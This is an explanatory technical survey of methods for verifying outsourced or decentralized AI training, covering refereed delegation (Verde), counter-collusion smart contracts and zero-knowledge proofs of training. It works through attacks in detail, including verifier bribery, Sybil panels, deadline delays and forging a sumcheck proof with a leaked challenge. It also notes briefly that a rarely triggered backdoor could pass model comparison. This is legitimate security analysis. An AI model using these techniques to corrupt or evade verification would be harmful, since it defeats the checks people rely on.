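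A change in payments on Templar would not settle the dispute about emissions, because the subnet's leadership had already cut trainers' pay. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, published shortly before the exit, reported that Templar destroyed half of the trainers' emissions during the Covenant-72B run and at least 95% after it ended. The people running a subnet can therefore withhold nearly all of the trainers' pay, whatever scores the verifiers give.

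Crowdfund Insider's *Covenant AI Announces Exit from Bittensor Project After Calling it Decentralization “Theatre”* (2026) reports that three people hold the keys needed to approve updates to the network's software. Dare claims that this arrangement is a façade and that Steeves is really in charge. Even if three people do share control, they could in principle change the 50% threshold or remove the clipping without owning any stake or bribing a verifier, so the honest majority that Yuma Consensus requires is not enough to protect the scores.

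## One honest participant can expose a false result (Verde)

OVIG, PoCQ and Bittensor all decide by counting votes or stake, so a large enough coalition can outvote a verifier who is right. In refereed delegation, several parties do the same computation, and if their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they differ and repeats only that step to see who is right. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed the method for customers who rent cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), proves that a customer with little computing power can find the correct answer as long as one server is honest. It also describes Quin, a prototype that applied the method to ordinary Windows programs.

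### Why colluders cannot outvote the honest party

Suppose a trainer and three verifiers report one result and a fourth verifier reports another. The first result would win a vote four to one, but a referee treats the two results as competing claims and ignores how many parties back each.

Both sides' records start from the same declared model but end with different results, so there must be a first step where they differ. Before that step, the colluders' record matches the honest verifier's and is therefore correct. At that step, both sides start from the same correct state but report different outcomes, so the colluders' outcome must be false. The referee repeats the step and rejects their claim. Colluders can choose where to put the false step, but they can't avoid having one, because their record has to lead from the agreed start to a false result.

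If there are more than two claims, the referee can settle them in pairs. The honest party wins every dispute it enters, so its result is the last one left. The method fails if nobody is honest. Colluders who all report the same false result never trigger a dispute, and if they report different false results, the referee accepts the last one left.

Because one honest verifier can expose a false result, a randomly drawn panel fails only if all its members collude. If 30% of a large pool colludes and each update gets ten verifiers, the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 updates is about 0.6%. A majority vote needs a panel of 105 for similar safety. Even when most of the pool colludes, adding verifiers makes this method safer, though it makes a majority vote less safe. If 70% of the pool colludes, only 0.06% of 21-member panels consist entirely of colluders.

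Verde needs only one honest participant, but it doesn't reduce computation. Each verifier repeats the whole training run, whereas an OVIG panel replays a sample, so ten Verde verifiers add at least ten training runs.

### Finding the disputed step

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted refereed delegation to neural networks. Most of the team worked at Gensyn, a company that set out to build a market for computing power. The client specifies the starting model, the data and the training settings. The trainer and each verifier then run the job, save checkpoints and publish a fingerprint of the final checkpoint. If the fingerprints match, the job is finished.

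Suppose they differ after a run of 1,024 steps because the trainer cheated at step 700. The original method finds that step by binary search, halving the disputed range of steps with each question.

| Question | Compare fingerprints after step | Result | The first false step is among steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | same | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | different | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | same | 641–768 |
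| 4 | 704 | different | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | same | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | same | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | same | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | different | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | same | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | same | 700 |

Ten questions are always enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A run of a million steps needs 20.

Verde reduces the number of rounds by having each side send many fingerprints at once. With 32 per round, each side first sends its fingerprints after steps 32, 64, 96 and so on. The fingerprints match at step 672 and differ at step 704. Both sides then rerun steps 673 to 704 and send a fingerprint after each one. These first differ at step 700, so the second round identifies the disputed step. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, each side has sent about 2 kilobytes in total.

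The parties do not fingerprint every training step because that would slow training. Hashing the full training state of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took Arun and colleagues about 15 seconds. Saving more checkpoints reduces rerunning in a dispute but takes more storage. With 20 checkpoints per round, each side reruns less than 6% of the job and stores a few hundred gigabytes for that model. With 100, each side reruns about 1% and stores a few terabytes.

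### Finding the disputed operation

The referee could now repeat step 700 itself, but it would have to download a checkpoint of many gigabytes and have enough memory to train the model. Verde instead searches within the step. A training step is a fixed sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications, each of which takes inputs from earlier ones. For every operation, each side fingerprints a record of what the operation does, where its inputs come from, and its input and output values. The referee compares the two lists of fingerprints to find the first operation where they differ.

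The trainer can't invent a new list at this stage to hide the false operation. The checkpoint fingerprint is the top of a Merkle tree, which combines the operations' fingerprints in pairs until one remains. Changing any operation's record would change the fingerprint that the trainer has already sent.

What the referee does next depends on how the two records differ:

- If they name different operations or connections, the referee looks at the client's description of the model.
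- If they give different inputs, the referee traces the disputed input to its source. For an input from the starting checkpoint, it asks for a short proof that the value belongs to that checkpoint, and only the honest side can give one. For an input from an earlier operation, it looks up that operation's output, on which both sides already agree.
- If they agree on everything except the output, the referee has to calculate. If both sides say that the operation multiplies 2 by 3, for example, and one reports 6 and the other 7, the referee does the multiplication.

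A single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can also split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

### Making honest machines agree

This search works only if honest machines produce identical numbers. If they round differently, the search will find an honest rounding difference and the referee will blame one side for it. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of arithmetic. Each entry in the product of two matrices A and B is a sum:

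C_ij = A_i1·B_1j + A_i2·B_2j + … + A_iK·B_Kj

RepOps lets a chip calculate different entries in any order, or all at once, but makes it add the terms within each entry from left to right. This leaves some of the chip's parallel units idle. The table shows how much longer models took with RepOps than with standard software.

| Model | NVIDIA chip | Running the model | Training it |
|---|---|---|---|
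| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (only a small set of added parameters) |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the overhead of multiplying large matrices, under 30% in one place and up to 70% in another. On the A100, a trainer and one verifier together would use about 2 × 1.67 = 3.3 times as much compute as an ordinary training run of the 1-billion-parameter model. On the older T4, the figure would be 9.5 times.

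In these tests, RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers and on one chip at a time. Developers train large models on many chips, which have to combine their results in a fixed order too. Arun and colleagues left that to future work.

### Logging how the trainer rounded

The 2024 scheme of Srivastava and colleagues lets the chips add in any order and corrects the rounding instead. If values are rounded to whole numbers, the trainer's chip might get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while the auditor's chip gets 2.5001 and would round up to 3. The trainer logs "down", so the auditor also rounds down to 2. But copying every decision would cause errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor 1.9999, both should round to 2, but an auditor told to round down would get 1. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" when its value is close to the rounded result.

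The logs are large, at about 20 MB per training step for GPT-2 and 96 MB for ResNet-50, an image model. A run of 1,024 steps with GPT-2 would need about 20 GB. The auditor used almost none of the logged data, making at most about 25 corrections per step. Training took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. RepOps slowed training more than this in most of its tests, though those used different models and chips. Arun and colleagues object that rounding differences may be too large for the extra precision to absorb. They also say the log came from a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, but Srivastava and colleagues used the 117-million-parameter version, so the larger model's log would presumably be even bigger.

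The log also lets a dishonest trainer influence its auditor's results to some extent. Under the rule published in March 2024, the auditor follows the log without checking that its own value is near the halfway point. A trainer could write "down" next to a value that the auditor calculates as 2.9, and the auditor would round it to 2. In practice, each change would affect only the last digit of a 32-bit number, and the auditor could refuse corrections to values far from the halfway point. RepOps avoids the problem because the verifier needs no rounding instructions from the trainer.

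Srivastava and colleagues rely on one trusted auditor, such as a non-profit. A judge sees only the disputes this auditor raises, so if the trainer bribes the auditor, nobody else can expose a false result. In Verde, the client can add verifiers until it believes at least one is honest.

### How the one-honest assumption fails

Adding verifiers does not help if they all belong to the same owner. A trainer that registers ten accounts and fills all ten verifier places can run the job once, or not at all, and report the same result ten times. Verifiers with separate owners can also fail together. Arun and colleagues mention verifiers that rent machines in the same data centre, where one intruder or dishonest operator could alter every result.

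Someone must also pay for the second computation, a problem Arun and colleagues leave to future work. Rewarding verifiers for exposing false results leads to the verifier's dilemma, because a system that deters cheating leaves them little to find. If the client pays a flat fee instead, a lazy verifier can copy the trainer's final fingerprint. Verde's search starts only when the final fingerprints differ, so nobody will ask the copier for its intermediate ones. Commit-reveal prevents this copying, but the trainer can still pass its result to a verifier privately. Some contracts try to prevent such collusion by rewarding a colluder that betrays the deal.

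An honest verifier's challenge also has to arrive in time. Any working system needs deadlines, because a party that is about to lose could otherwise stop answering. Srivastava and colleagues treat a trainer that does not answer in time as having failed the audit. But an honest party can also lose by missing a deadline. Base, a blockchain that settles disputes over its own transaction records, lets anyone close a dispute after a set time, according to its documentation, and the original claim stands if nobody has successfully challenged it.

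Such deadlines are hard to meet when training takes weeks. If a job takes 30 days and the verifier starts only when it ends, a seven-day limit for objections will pass long before the verifier finishes its own run. To object in time, the verifier would have to train alongside the trainer. Once a dispute begins, it must also rerun part of the job. If it saved 20 checkpoints per round, it must rerun up to 5% of the job, which takes a day and a half. If it saved 100, the rerun takes up to about seven hours. An attacker who keeps the verifier offline for that long can win the dispute without bribing it.

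Colluders can also delay the honest verifier by forcing it into many disputes. If 31 colluders each submit a different false result, and the verifier must dispute them one at a time, rerunning about 3% of the job each time, it will rerun almost the whole job. In a knockout tournament of all 32 claims, it faces only five opponents and reruns about 16%. Requiring deposits would make such delays expensive for the colluders.

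### Who acts as the referee

In the simplest arrangement, the client is the referee. A client that wants a good model has no reason to approve a bad one, and it needs only enough computing power to run one operation. It might falsely reject good work to avoid paying, but the trainer can ask anyone else to check the disputed operation. This arrangement fails if the client wants the false result too, for example because it needs to show a regulator that its model was trained only on permitted data. The client and the trainer can then collude, and the client won't hire an honest verifier.

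A program on a blockchain can serve as a referee that can't be bribed. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* presents protocols for two or more servers with such a referee, and proves them secure in a formal model. Neural networks are harder to referee this way because Ethereum's standard environment for programs has no built-in support for floating-point arithmetic, which AI chips use. Arun and colleagues had not yet written a referee for that environment. The program is also only as trustworthy as the people who can change its code and the operators who decide whether it receives the honest party's messages.

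Gensyn's announcement, *Verde*, also allows a jury of verifiers to settle disputes. The result then depends on an honest majority of jurors, which refereed delegation was supposed to make unnecessary. A trainer facing ten verifiers and a jury of five needs to bribe only three jurors, rather than all ten verifiers. Unlike a panel that judges a whole training run, the jury rules on a single operation, so outsiders can repeat the calculation and prove that a verdict was false. But this helps only if somebody has the power to overturn the verdict or punish the jurors.

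Requiring a larger majority can make bribery harder or easier, depending on whether the majority is needed to approve the trainer's result or to reject it. If a jury of five needs four votes to approve, the trainer has to bribe four jurors instead of three. If it needs four votes to reject, bribing two is enough, because only three are left to vote against the result. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* argues that a report from a neutral AI model would let systems that settle disputes about real-world events, such as whether a flight was late, raise their voting threshold without making their decisions less accurate.

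### Comparing models instead of checking a computation

Refereed delegation needs a fully specified computation that both sides can repeat, but a buyer choosing between two finished models may not know how either was trained. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026; first released in October 2025) extends the idea to this case. Two provers, one of them honest, help a learner decide which model makes fewer errors. The paper's example is a choice between models that predict how proteins interact, where checking one prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment.

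In the simplest version, the learner picks random test cases and asks each prover for the two models' predictions and the true answers. If the provers disagree, the learner picks one disputed value and checks it with an experiment. Whoever reported that value falsely is the dishonest prover, so the learner uses the other prover's answers for every case. The learner therefore needs only one experiment, however many false answers the dishonest prover gave.

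Ignoring constant factors, comparing two models to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 test cases. The learner has to get only one true answer itself here, compared with about 100 in an earlier method that uses a single untrusted prover. The provers still have to find the other answers, but they need only about 100 if the learner also accepts a model with up to 10% more errors than the better one.

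If both models are very accurate, they will rarely differ on random cases, so the learner needs samples from the cases where they disagree. It uses a search like Verde's to check that the provers chose these samples correctly. One prover states a total over all possible inputs and over each half of them, and the other points to a half where the statement is false. They continue halving until one input is left, which the learner checks. The learner does little work, but an honest prover may have to examine every possible input, about a trillion for a 40-bit input. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this exponential work if the provers can only query the models. They also give an efficient method for models that depend on a few known parts of the input.

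The protocol measures average error and does not show whether a model was trained as declared, so a model with a rarely triggered backdoor could still win. It also fails if the provers collude, because they can report the same false answers and the learner then has no disagreement to check. Canetti and colleagues expect that provers with opposing interests could replace the honest one, but their proofs assume that one prover follows the protocol.

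### What Gensyn runs today

Canetti and colleagues cite Verde as a commercial use of refereed delegation. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes one such use, an AI evaluation tool in which several providers run the same task and the client settles disagreements. Gensyn's main products now check the output of finished models rather than training. In its developer documentation, Gensyn lists RL Swarm, its framework for training across many people's machines, as a legacy product and states that "No official swarms are running at this time."

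RepOps is still used in the company's Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), which runs models of up to 72 billion parameters and gives identical results on supported hardware. Each run produces a receipt with fingerprints of the model, prompt, settings and output. Ortega, Decker and Boneville explain in *Introducing REE* that verifying a receipt requires running the whole job again. This is practical for a single answer from a model, but much less so for a training run.

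The software version matters as well as the hardware. Gensyn warns that receipts from earlier versions of REE may fail when users verify them with the current one, so an honest verifier using the wrong version could report a false mismatch. Parts of REE are proprietary. If those parts contained an error or backdoor, every honest verifier could reproduce the same wrong result.

Gensyn uses REE in Delphi, a platform where people bet on the answers to questions and an AI model decides who was right. Gensyn (2025), a technical report on Delphi from December, describes settlement with Verde as a future addition. AAP's *Gensyn Launches Delphi, the AI-Powered Information Market*, a company press release from April 2026, claims that settlement by verifiable AI removes the risk of human manipulation. But Gensyn's *Building Delphi* explains that a market's creator can choose an ordinary hosted model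 instead of REE, and nobody can rerun such a model exactly. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* says that even with REE, the creator collects the model's data by hand. If the creator enters false data, every honest rerun will confirm the false result. Deposits are not yet in place either, and the company's disclosure on Blockworks says that Gensyn will phase them in.

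## Rewards for the party that reports the deal (counter-collusion contracts)

If the trainer and every verifier submit the same false result, Verde's referee has no dispute to resolve. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme to break up such agreements by paying one colluder to report the other. The scheme is for outsourced computing in general, not AI training. A client hires two cloud providers to do the same task and compares their results.

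"Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality" uses only two cloud providers because of cost. It estimates that moving to the cloud cuts a firm's computing costs by 50 to 69%, so a firm that paid three providers for every task would probably spend more than if it did the work itself. With only two providers, the client can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, and it will accept a wrong result if both submit the same one.

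The scheme involves three smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. The client offers the first and third. The cloud providers could write the second themselves, and Dong and colleagues include it to show how the first can fail.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of doing the task | 10 |
| w | Fee for each cloud | 12 |
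| ch | Cost of having an arbiter repeat the task | 30 |
| d | Deposit each cloud posts with the client | 50 |
| b | Bribe one cloud pays the other | 4 |
| t | Deposit each cloud posts to guarantee the collusion | 75 |

The example figures are invented, but they satisfy the paper's conditions:

w ≥ c, ch > 2w, d > c + ch, b < c, t > z + d − b

Here z = w − c + d − ch, which comes to 22, so t has to be more than 68.

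### The Prisoner's Contract

Each cloud posts the deposit d and submits a result before a deadline. If the results match, the client pays both clouds and returns their deposits. If they differ, an arbiter repeats the task, and any cloud that submitted a wrong result loses its deposit. If only one cloud was right, it receives its fee, its own deposit and whatever remains of the other's deposit after the arbiter's fee.

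| Results submitted | Cloud 1 earns | Cloud 2 earns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | w − c | w − c | 2 and 2 |
| Cloud 1 correct, cloud 2 wrong | z | −d | 22 and −50 |
| Both wrong and identical | w | w | 12 and 12 |
| Both wrong but different | −d | −d | −50 and −50 |

Each cloud could earn 12 instead of 2 by colluding. But a cloud that expects its partner to submit the agreed wrong result can earn 22 by submitting the correct one. If it expects its partner to be honest, cheating would cost it 50. Submitting the correct result is therefore the best choice either way, as long as d > c + ch, which makes z larger than w. *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (1/2)*, a blog post about the scheme, recommends agreeing to a proposal to cheat and then staying honest.

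The contract also makes copying risky. If a cloud asks its partner for the answer to save the cost of the task, the partner may give a false one, because doing so earns the partner 22.

### The Colluder's Contract

The Prisoner's Contract works only if the clouds can't make binding promises to each other, but a second smart contract lets them make such promises. One cloud, the ringleader, offers the other, the follower, a bribe b to submit an agreed wrong result r. Each deposits t in this second contract, and the ringleader adds the bribe. If both submit r, they get their deposits back and the follower receives the bribe. If only one submits r, it takes all the money in the second contract.

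| Results submitted | Ringleader earns | Follower earns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | w − c | w − c | 2 and 2 |
| Ringleader r, follower correct | t − d | z − t | 25 and −53 |
| Ringleader correct, follower r | z − t − b | t + b − d | −57 and 29 |
| Both r | w − b | w + b | 8 and 16 |

The follower now does better by submitting r, whatever the ringleader does. The ringleader can work this out, so it also submits r and earns 8 instead of losing 57. Both earn more than the 2 they would get for honest work.

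The condition on t is stricter than colluders need. It makes r the follower's best choice even if the ringleader breaks the deal. If each cloud expects the other to keep the deal, any t above d − c − ch (10 in the example) makes breaking it unprofitable.

Other researchers have studied similar side contracts on blockchains. *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (2023) proves that a large enough deposit removes any incentive to disobey a bribery contract after joining it. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) provides working code for contracts that bribe Ethereum's validators, who vote on new blocks. One contract pays validators when they submit a valid signature on the vote the briber wants, so neither side has to trust the other.

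### The Traitor's Contract

The client could respond with a bigger reward for honesty, but the clouds could then raise t, and so on. *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (2/2)* (2017) describes this as an endless loop. The Traitor's Contract instead rewards the follower for reporting the deal while appearing to keep it:

1. The ringleader signs the Colluder's Contract and pays in its money.
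2. The follower reports the deal before signing. The client puts w + 2d − ch into the Traitor's Contract, and the follower puts in ch.
3. The follower signs the Colluder's Contract and does the task. It submits r under the Prisoner's Contract and the correct result under the Traitor's Contract.
4. The client calls the arbiter even though the two official results match. The arbiter finds that both are wrong, and both clouds lose d.
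5. The Traitor's Contract returns the follower's ch and pays it w + 2d − ch. The Colluder's Contract pays it the bribe as well, because it submitted r.

In total, the follower earns

−d + (w + 2d − ch) − c + b = z + b

which is 26 in the example, compared with 16 if it keeps quiet. The ringleader loses d + b, or 54. A ringleader that foresees this will not propose the deal, because honest work earns it 2. Dong and colleagues prove that honest work by both clouds is the only equilibrium, so in theory nobody ever needs to file a report.

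A cloud that makes a false report loses ch if the arbiter finds that neither cloud cheated, and ends up with −28 instead of 2.

A true report costs the client no more than usual. The client collects both deposits (100 in total) and pays the arbiter 30 and the follower 82, for a net cost of 12, which equals one fee. The reward comes out of the ringleader's lost deposit.

### What the contracts cost to run

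Dong and colleagues ran all three contracts on the public Ethereum network in 2017. The Prisoner's Contract cost $0.65 in transaction fees, or $0.88 with a dispute. The Colluder's Contract cost $0.42 and the Traitor's Contract $0.53. Ether, the network's currency, was worth about $87 at the time. According to the later blog post, its price then rose to about $360, which would have increased the fees. The tests did not examine whether competing firms would betray each other.

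The deposits are a much larger burden than the fees. Since d > c + ch, ch > 2w and w ≥ c, each cloud must post a deposit of more than three times the cost of the task. If the task costs $1 million and the other amounts stay in the same proportions as in the example, each cloud posts $5 million. The client locks up $5.4 million at the start, for the fees and the arbiter, and another $8.2 million if someone reports a deal.

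### If the side contract punishes reports

Dong and colleagues argue that the clouds can't defeat the Traitor's Contract with another contract. Once the arbiter repeats the task, what a cloud receives from the client depends only on whether that cloud cheated. But the clouds could write a side contract that punishes them for any call to the arbiter. The client normally has no reason to dispute matching results, so a dispute suggests one of the colluders has reported the deal.

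Suppose the Colluder's Contract destroyed both deposits and cancelled the bribe whenever the arbiter was called after both clouds had submitted r. The follower would then earn z − t = −53 by reporting and 16 by not reporting. The Colluder's Contract could detect the dispute because the Prisoner's Contract records it on the blockchain. The paper does not analyse such a clause.

*Smart Reputation-Based Counter-Collusion Contracts for Cloud Verification* (Wang, Ren and Song) proposes a public contract that lets a party report an attempt to collude before both sides have signed anything. A party that reports this early has no deposit in the side contract to lose. But nobody has submitted a wrong result yet, so the report has to rest on other evidence, such as the ringleader's offer.

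### If both clouds have the same owner

Dong and colleagues assume that each cloud acts in its own interest, but an owner of both clouds cares only about their combined earnings. The owner earns 4 in total by doing the task honestly on both clouds, 14 by doing it once and submitting the result twice, and 24 by submitting the same wrong result twice. It needs no side contract, because a bribe would only move money between its own accounts.

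The reward for reporting has no effect on such an owner either. One cloud would earn 26 and the other would lose 54, for a combined loss of 28. A larger deposit does not change that total, because the deposit passes from one of the owner's clouds to the other. The client therefore has to find out who owns the two providers before hiring them, the same problem that Sybil identities cause for a panel.

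### If the same parties meet again

The paper covers a single job and leaves repeated dealings to future work. Over many jobs, two clouds can collude without a side contract because each has future profits to lose. Suppose they submit the same wrong result every time and earn 12 each per job. A cloud that betrays the other earns 22 once, but its partner never colludes with it again, so it earns only 2 on each later job. Colluding pays at least as well as betrayal if the chance of another job together is at least

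(d − c − ch) / (d − ch)

or 50% in the example. The calculation is the same whether the traitor submits the correct result openly or uses the Traitor's Contract. Doubling the deposit to 100 raises the threshold to 86%, and no deposit raises it to 100%. Pairing providers at random from a large pool would help more, because the same two would rarely meet again.

Wang, Ren and Song similarly criticize schemes that rely on deposits, arguing that collusion becomes more profitable over repeated jobs and that the clouds learn to trust each other. They propose a reputation certificate that the client's contract updates after each job, so a cloud caught cheating loses future work. This works only if the cloud can't start again under a new name, which is why Dong and colleagues prefer deposits to the threat of a bad reputation.

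### If the arbiter might be corrupt

The arbiter has to be able to repeat the whole task and has to report the result honestly. If the ringleader has bribed the arbiter to approve r, a follower that reports the deal loses ch as though its report were false. It ends up with

w − c − ch + b = −24

The follower gets 26 if it reports to an honest arbiter and 16 if it stays silent. It should report only if it thinks the arbiter is more than 80% likely to be honest. A ringleader may not need to bribe the arbiter if it can persuade the follower that it has.

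The client has to be honest too, as Dong and colleagues assume. If the client secretly wants the wrong result, the follower would be reporting the deal to one of the colluders.

### If a wrong result is worth more than the deposit

Dong and colleagues assume that no outsider funds the collusion, such as a client's rival that wants the result to be wrong. The ringleader then gains only c, the cost it saves by skipping the task, so it would never pay a larger bribe. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023), a later protocol for finding the records that private datasets have in common, uses the same contract and sets the same limit.

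If outside money is available, Dong and colleagues suggest raising the deposit until it exceeds the extra gain. The amount required depends on how the ringleader pays the bribe. In the original Colluder's Contract, the follower receives the bribe whether or not it reports, so a larger bribe doesn't buy its silence. But the ringleader could pay only if the client accepts r. The follower would then earn w + b by keeping quiet and z by reporting, so silence would pay better if

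b > d − c − ch

In the example, any bribe above 10 is enough. Let G be the ringleader's outside gain from the wrong result. The ringleader can then afford a bribe of up to c + G, and the client has to set

d > 2c + ch + G

If G is 1,000, the deposit has to exceed 1,050, which is 105 times the cost of the task. An honest provider would have to post the same deposit. The client usually can't observe G, and for some results, such as a hidden backdoor in a widely used model, G could exceed any deposit a provider could post.

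Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, study a related problem, bribery on blockchains whose participants vote in proportion to their stake. They analyse penalties as a defence when the attacker pays participants to obey, whether or not the attack succeeds. With penalties, there is an equilibrium in which nobody takes a bribe, because nobody gains by being the only one to take one. But there is a second equilibrium in which everyone takes a bribe and the attack succeeds.

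They also find that this second equilibrium becomes cheaper for the attacker to maintain if the attack sharply lowers the price of the blockchain's currency. Participants hold their deposits in that currency, so the penalty loses value too. The same could happen in a training network that takes deposits in its own token, if news of a corrupted model caused the token's price to collapse.

### Applying the contracts to a trainer and a verifier

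Dong and colleagues do not discuss training, so we can only infer how far their scheme carries over. The closest match is a trainer and a verifier that both run the whole job and submit fingerprints of the final checkpoint, as in Verde. The deposits, the bribe and the reward for reporting would then work as in the example. The verifier would also have a reason to do the work, since it has to submit its own result rather than just report "pass".

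Comparing the results works only if training is exactly reproducible. Otherwise, rounding differences could give the trainer, the verifier and the arbiter three different fingerprints, and under the Prisoner's Contract both honest parties would lose their deposits. If the client accepted small differences instead, a verifier that reported a bad update within the tolerance could not prove that the update was bad.

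The arbiter is a bigger obstacle, because few organisations could repeat a large training run. Verde's dispute search would help, because a verifier that reports the deal also submits the correct result, which gives the referee two results to compare. That would make ch very small. With no outside gains, the minimum deposit would then fall from more than three times the cost of training to about twice that cost, or to about equal to it if the trainer can't make the bribe depend on success. The client would have to set a separate penalty for false reports, because losing so small a ch would deter nobody.

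A verifier that replays only a sample, as in OVIG, has much lower costs than the trainer. If c_T is the cost the trainer saves by cheating and c_V the verifier's cost of producing the evidence, the condition on the trainer's deposit becomes

d > c_T + c_V + ch + G

A report could also make up for replaying only a small sample of training intervals, because a verifier that takes a bribe to overlook a particular interval can tell the arbiter which one to replay. This doesn't work if the trainer pays the verifier to approve everything and never reveals where it cheated.

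Most panels have more than one verifier, and designs for two parties do not automatically extend to larger groups. *Smart Contracts for Incentivized Outsourcing of Computation* (Küpçü and Safavi-Naini, 2021) again has the client hire two contractors. In *Delegate*, Biçer and Küpçü (2026) criticise earlier schemes for covering only two contractors or lacking a security proof against coalitions whose members cooperate fully. They claim such a proof for their own protocol, which also uses commitments to stop contractors from copying each other's answers.

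*Proof of Diligence* (2024) uses rewards for reporting collusion in groups of verifiers. Its verifiers, called watchtowers, check rollups, which process transactions outside a main blockchain. Watchtowers may agree to share one check or skip the work, so the rollup's operator offers a bounty to the first one that exposes such an agreement. The paper claims that this leaves only one equilibrium, in which every watchtower checks independently. On a panel that verifies AI training, each additional colluder would be another possible informer, provided that the colluding accounts belong to different people.

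## Evidence that anyone can check (zero-knowledge proofs, Training Witnesses and attested hardware)

The contracts of Dong and colleagues need an honest arbiter who can repeat the task. A cryptographic proof removes that need, because the trainer publishes the proof with its update and anyone can run a short program that accepts or rejects it. A bribed verifier can still claim that a false proof is valid, but anyone else who runs the program will find that it isn't.

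A zero-knowledge proof also keeps private inputs secret. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of banks that jointly train a model to detect money laundering. Each bank can prove to the government that it trained correctly without revealing its customers' records. The hospitals in PoCQ could use such proofs in the same way.

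If checking a proof takes a fraction of a second, the verifier's dilemma largely disappears, because people need little reward for doing it. The heavy computation falls to the trainer, who has to produce the proof.

### Proving one gradient step

The trainer first publishes commitments to the starting parameters, the batch of examples and the new parameters. It then proves that applying the declared training rule to the starting parameters and the batch produces the new parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for LoRA, a way to adapt a language model with fewer resources by training small added matrices while the original model stays fixed. The proof covers the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, the backward pass, which computes the gradient, and the parameter update.

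Most of this work is matrix multiplication, and every entry in a matrix product is a sum. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the trainer claims that 2·5 + 3·4 = 22. The line A(x) = 2 + x passes through the first factors, 2 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1. The line B(x) = 5 − x passes through the second factors, 5 and 4. The sum is therefore g(0) + g(1), where

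g(x) = A(x) · B(x) = 10 + 3x − x²

The trainer sends g, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 10 + 12 = 22. The verifier then picks a random number, say 7, and asks for A(7) and B(7). The trainer sends 9 and −2 with a short proof that they match its commitments. The verifier checks that their product, −18, equals g(7).

A trainer that claims the sum is 23 has to send a different polynomial, such as 10 + 4x − x². At x = 7 this gives −11 instead of −18, so the check fails. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at most at two points, and real proofs often draw x from around 2²⁵⁶ numbers, so a false polynomial has almost no chance of passing. For longer sums, each round of questions halves the number of terms left, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

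Some steps in a neural network, such as exponentials, are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. For these, the trainer proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table.

The verifier has to pick its random number after the trainer sends the polynomial. If a bribed verifier reveals beforehand that it will pick 7, the trainer can send 17 − 12x + x². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 17 + 6 = 23, and its value at 7 is −18, so the false claim passes both checks. Outsiders who read the exchange later can't tell that the two parties agreed on the number in advance. A proof that relies on a verifier's questions should therefore convince only someone who trusts that verifier.

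The usual remedy is the Fiat–Shamir transform, which computes each number from a hash of everything the trainer has sent so far. Anyone can recompute the number, and changing the polynomial changes it. Some research code omits this step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested a public release of zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's outputs, and that release still relies on questions from the verifier.

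Some commitment schemes, including the widely used KZG, need public values computed from a secret number, and anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs. Usually many people contribute to the secret, so a forgery is possible only if all of them collude.

### Linking the steps into one run

As with OVIG's intervals, the commitment at the end of one step must match the one at the start of the next, so that the trainer can't combine steps from different runs.

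Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, also make each proof cover the one before it. For example, the proof for step 2 shows that the trainer computed step 2 correctly and that the proof for step 1 was valid. The last proof therefore covers the whole run. It is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps the run had.

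*zkLoRA* covers a single step, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines the proofs of individual steps in stages. On a laptop, checking the proof of one step took 7.6 milliseconds, so checking 10,000 one by one would take 76 seconds. Checking the combined proof for 10,000 steps took 132 milliseconds, and checking the final proof for the whole run took 181 milliseconds.

Such a proof covers every step, whereas OVIG checks only a sample of intervals and could miss a single bad one in 1,000.

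### What the proofs cost

Early work dealt with small models. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Not counting an earlier phase that does not depend on the data, the trainer needed close to an hour for the phase that does and under ten minutes for the online phase.

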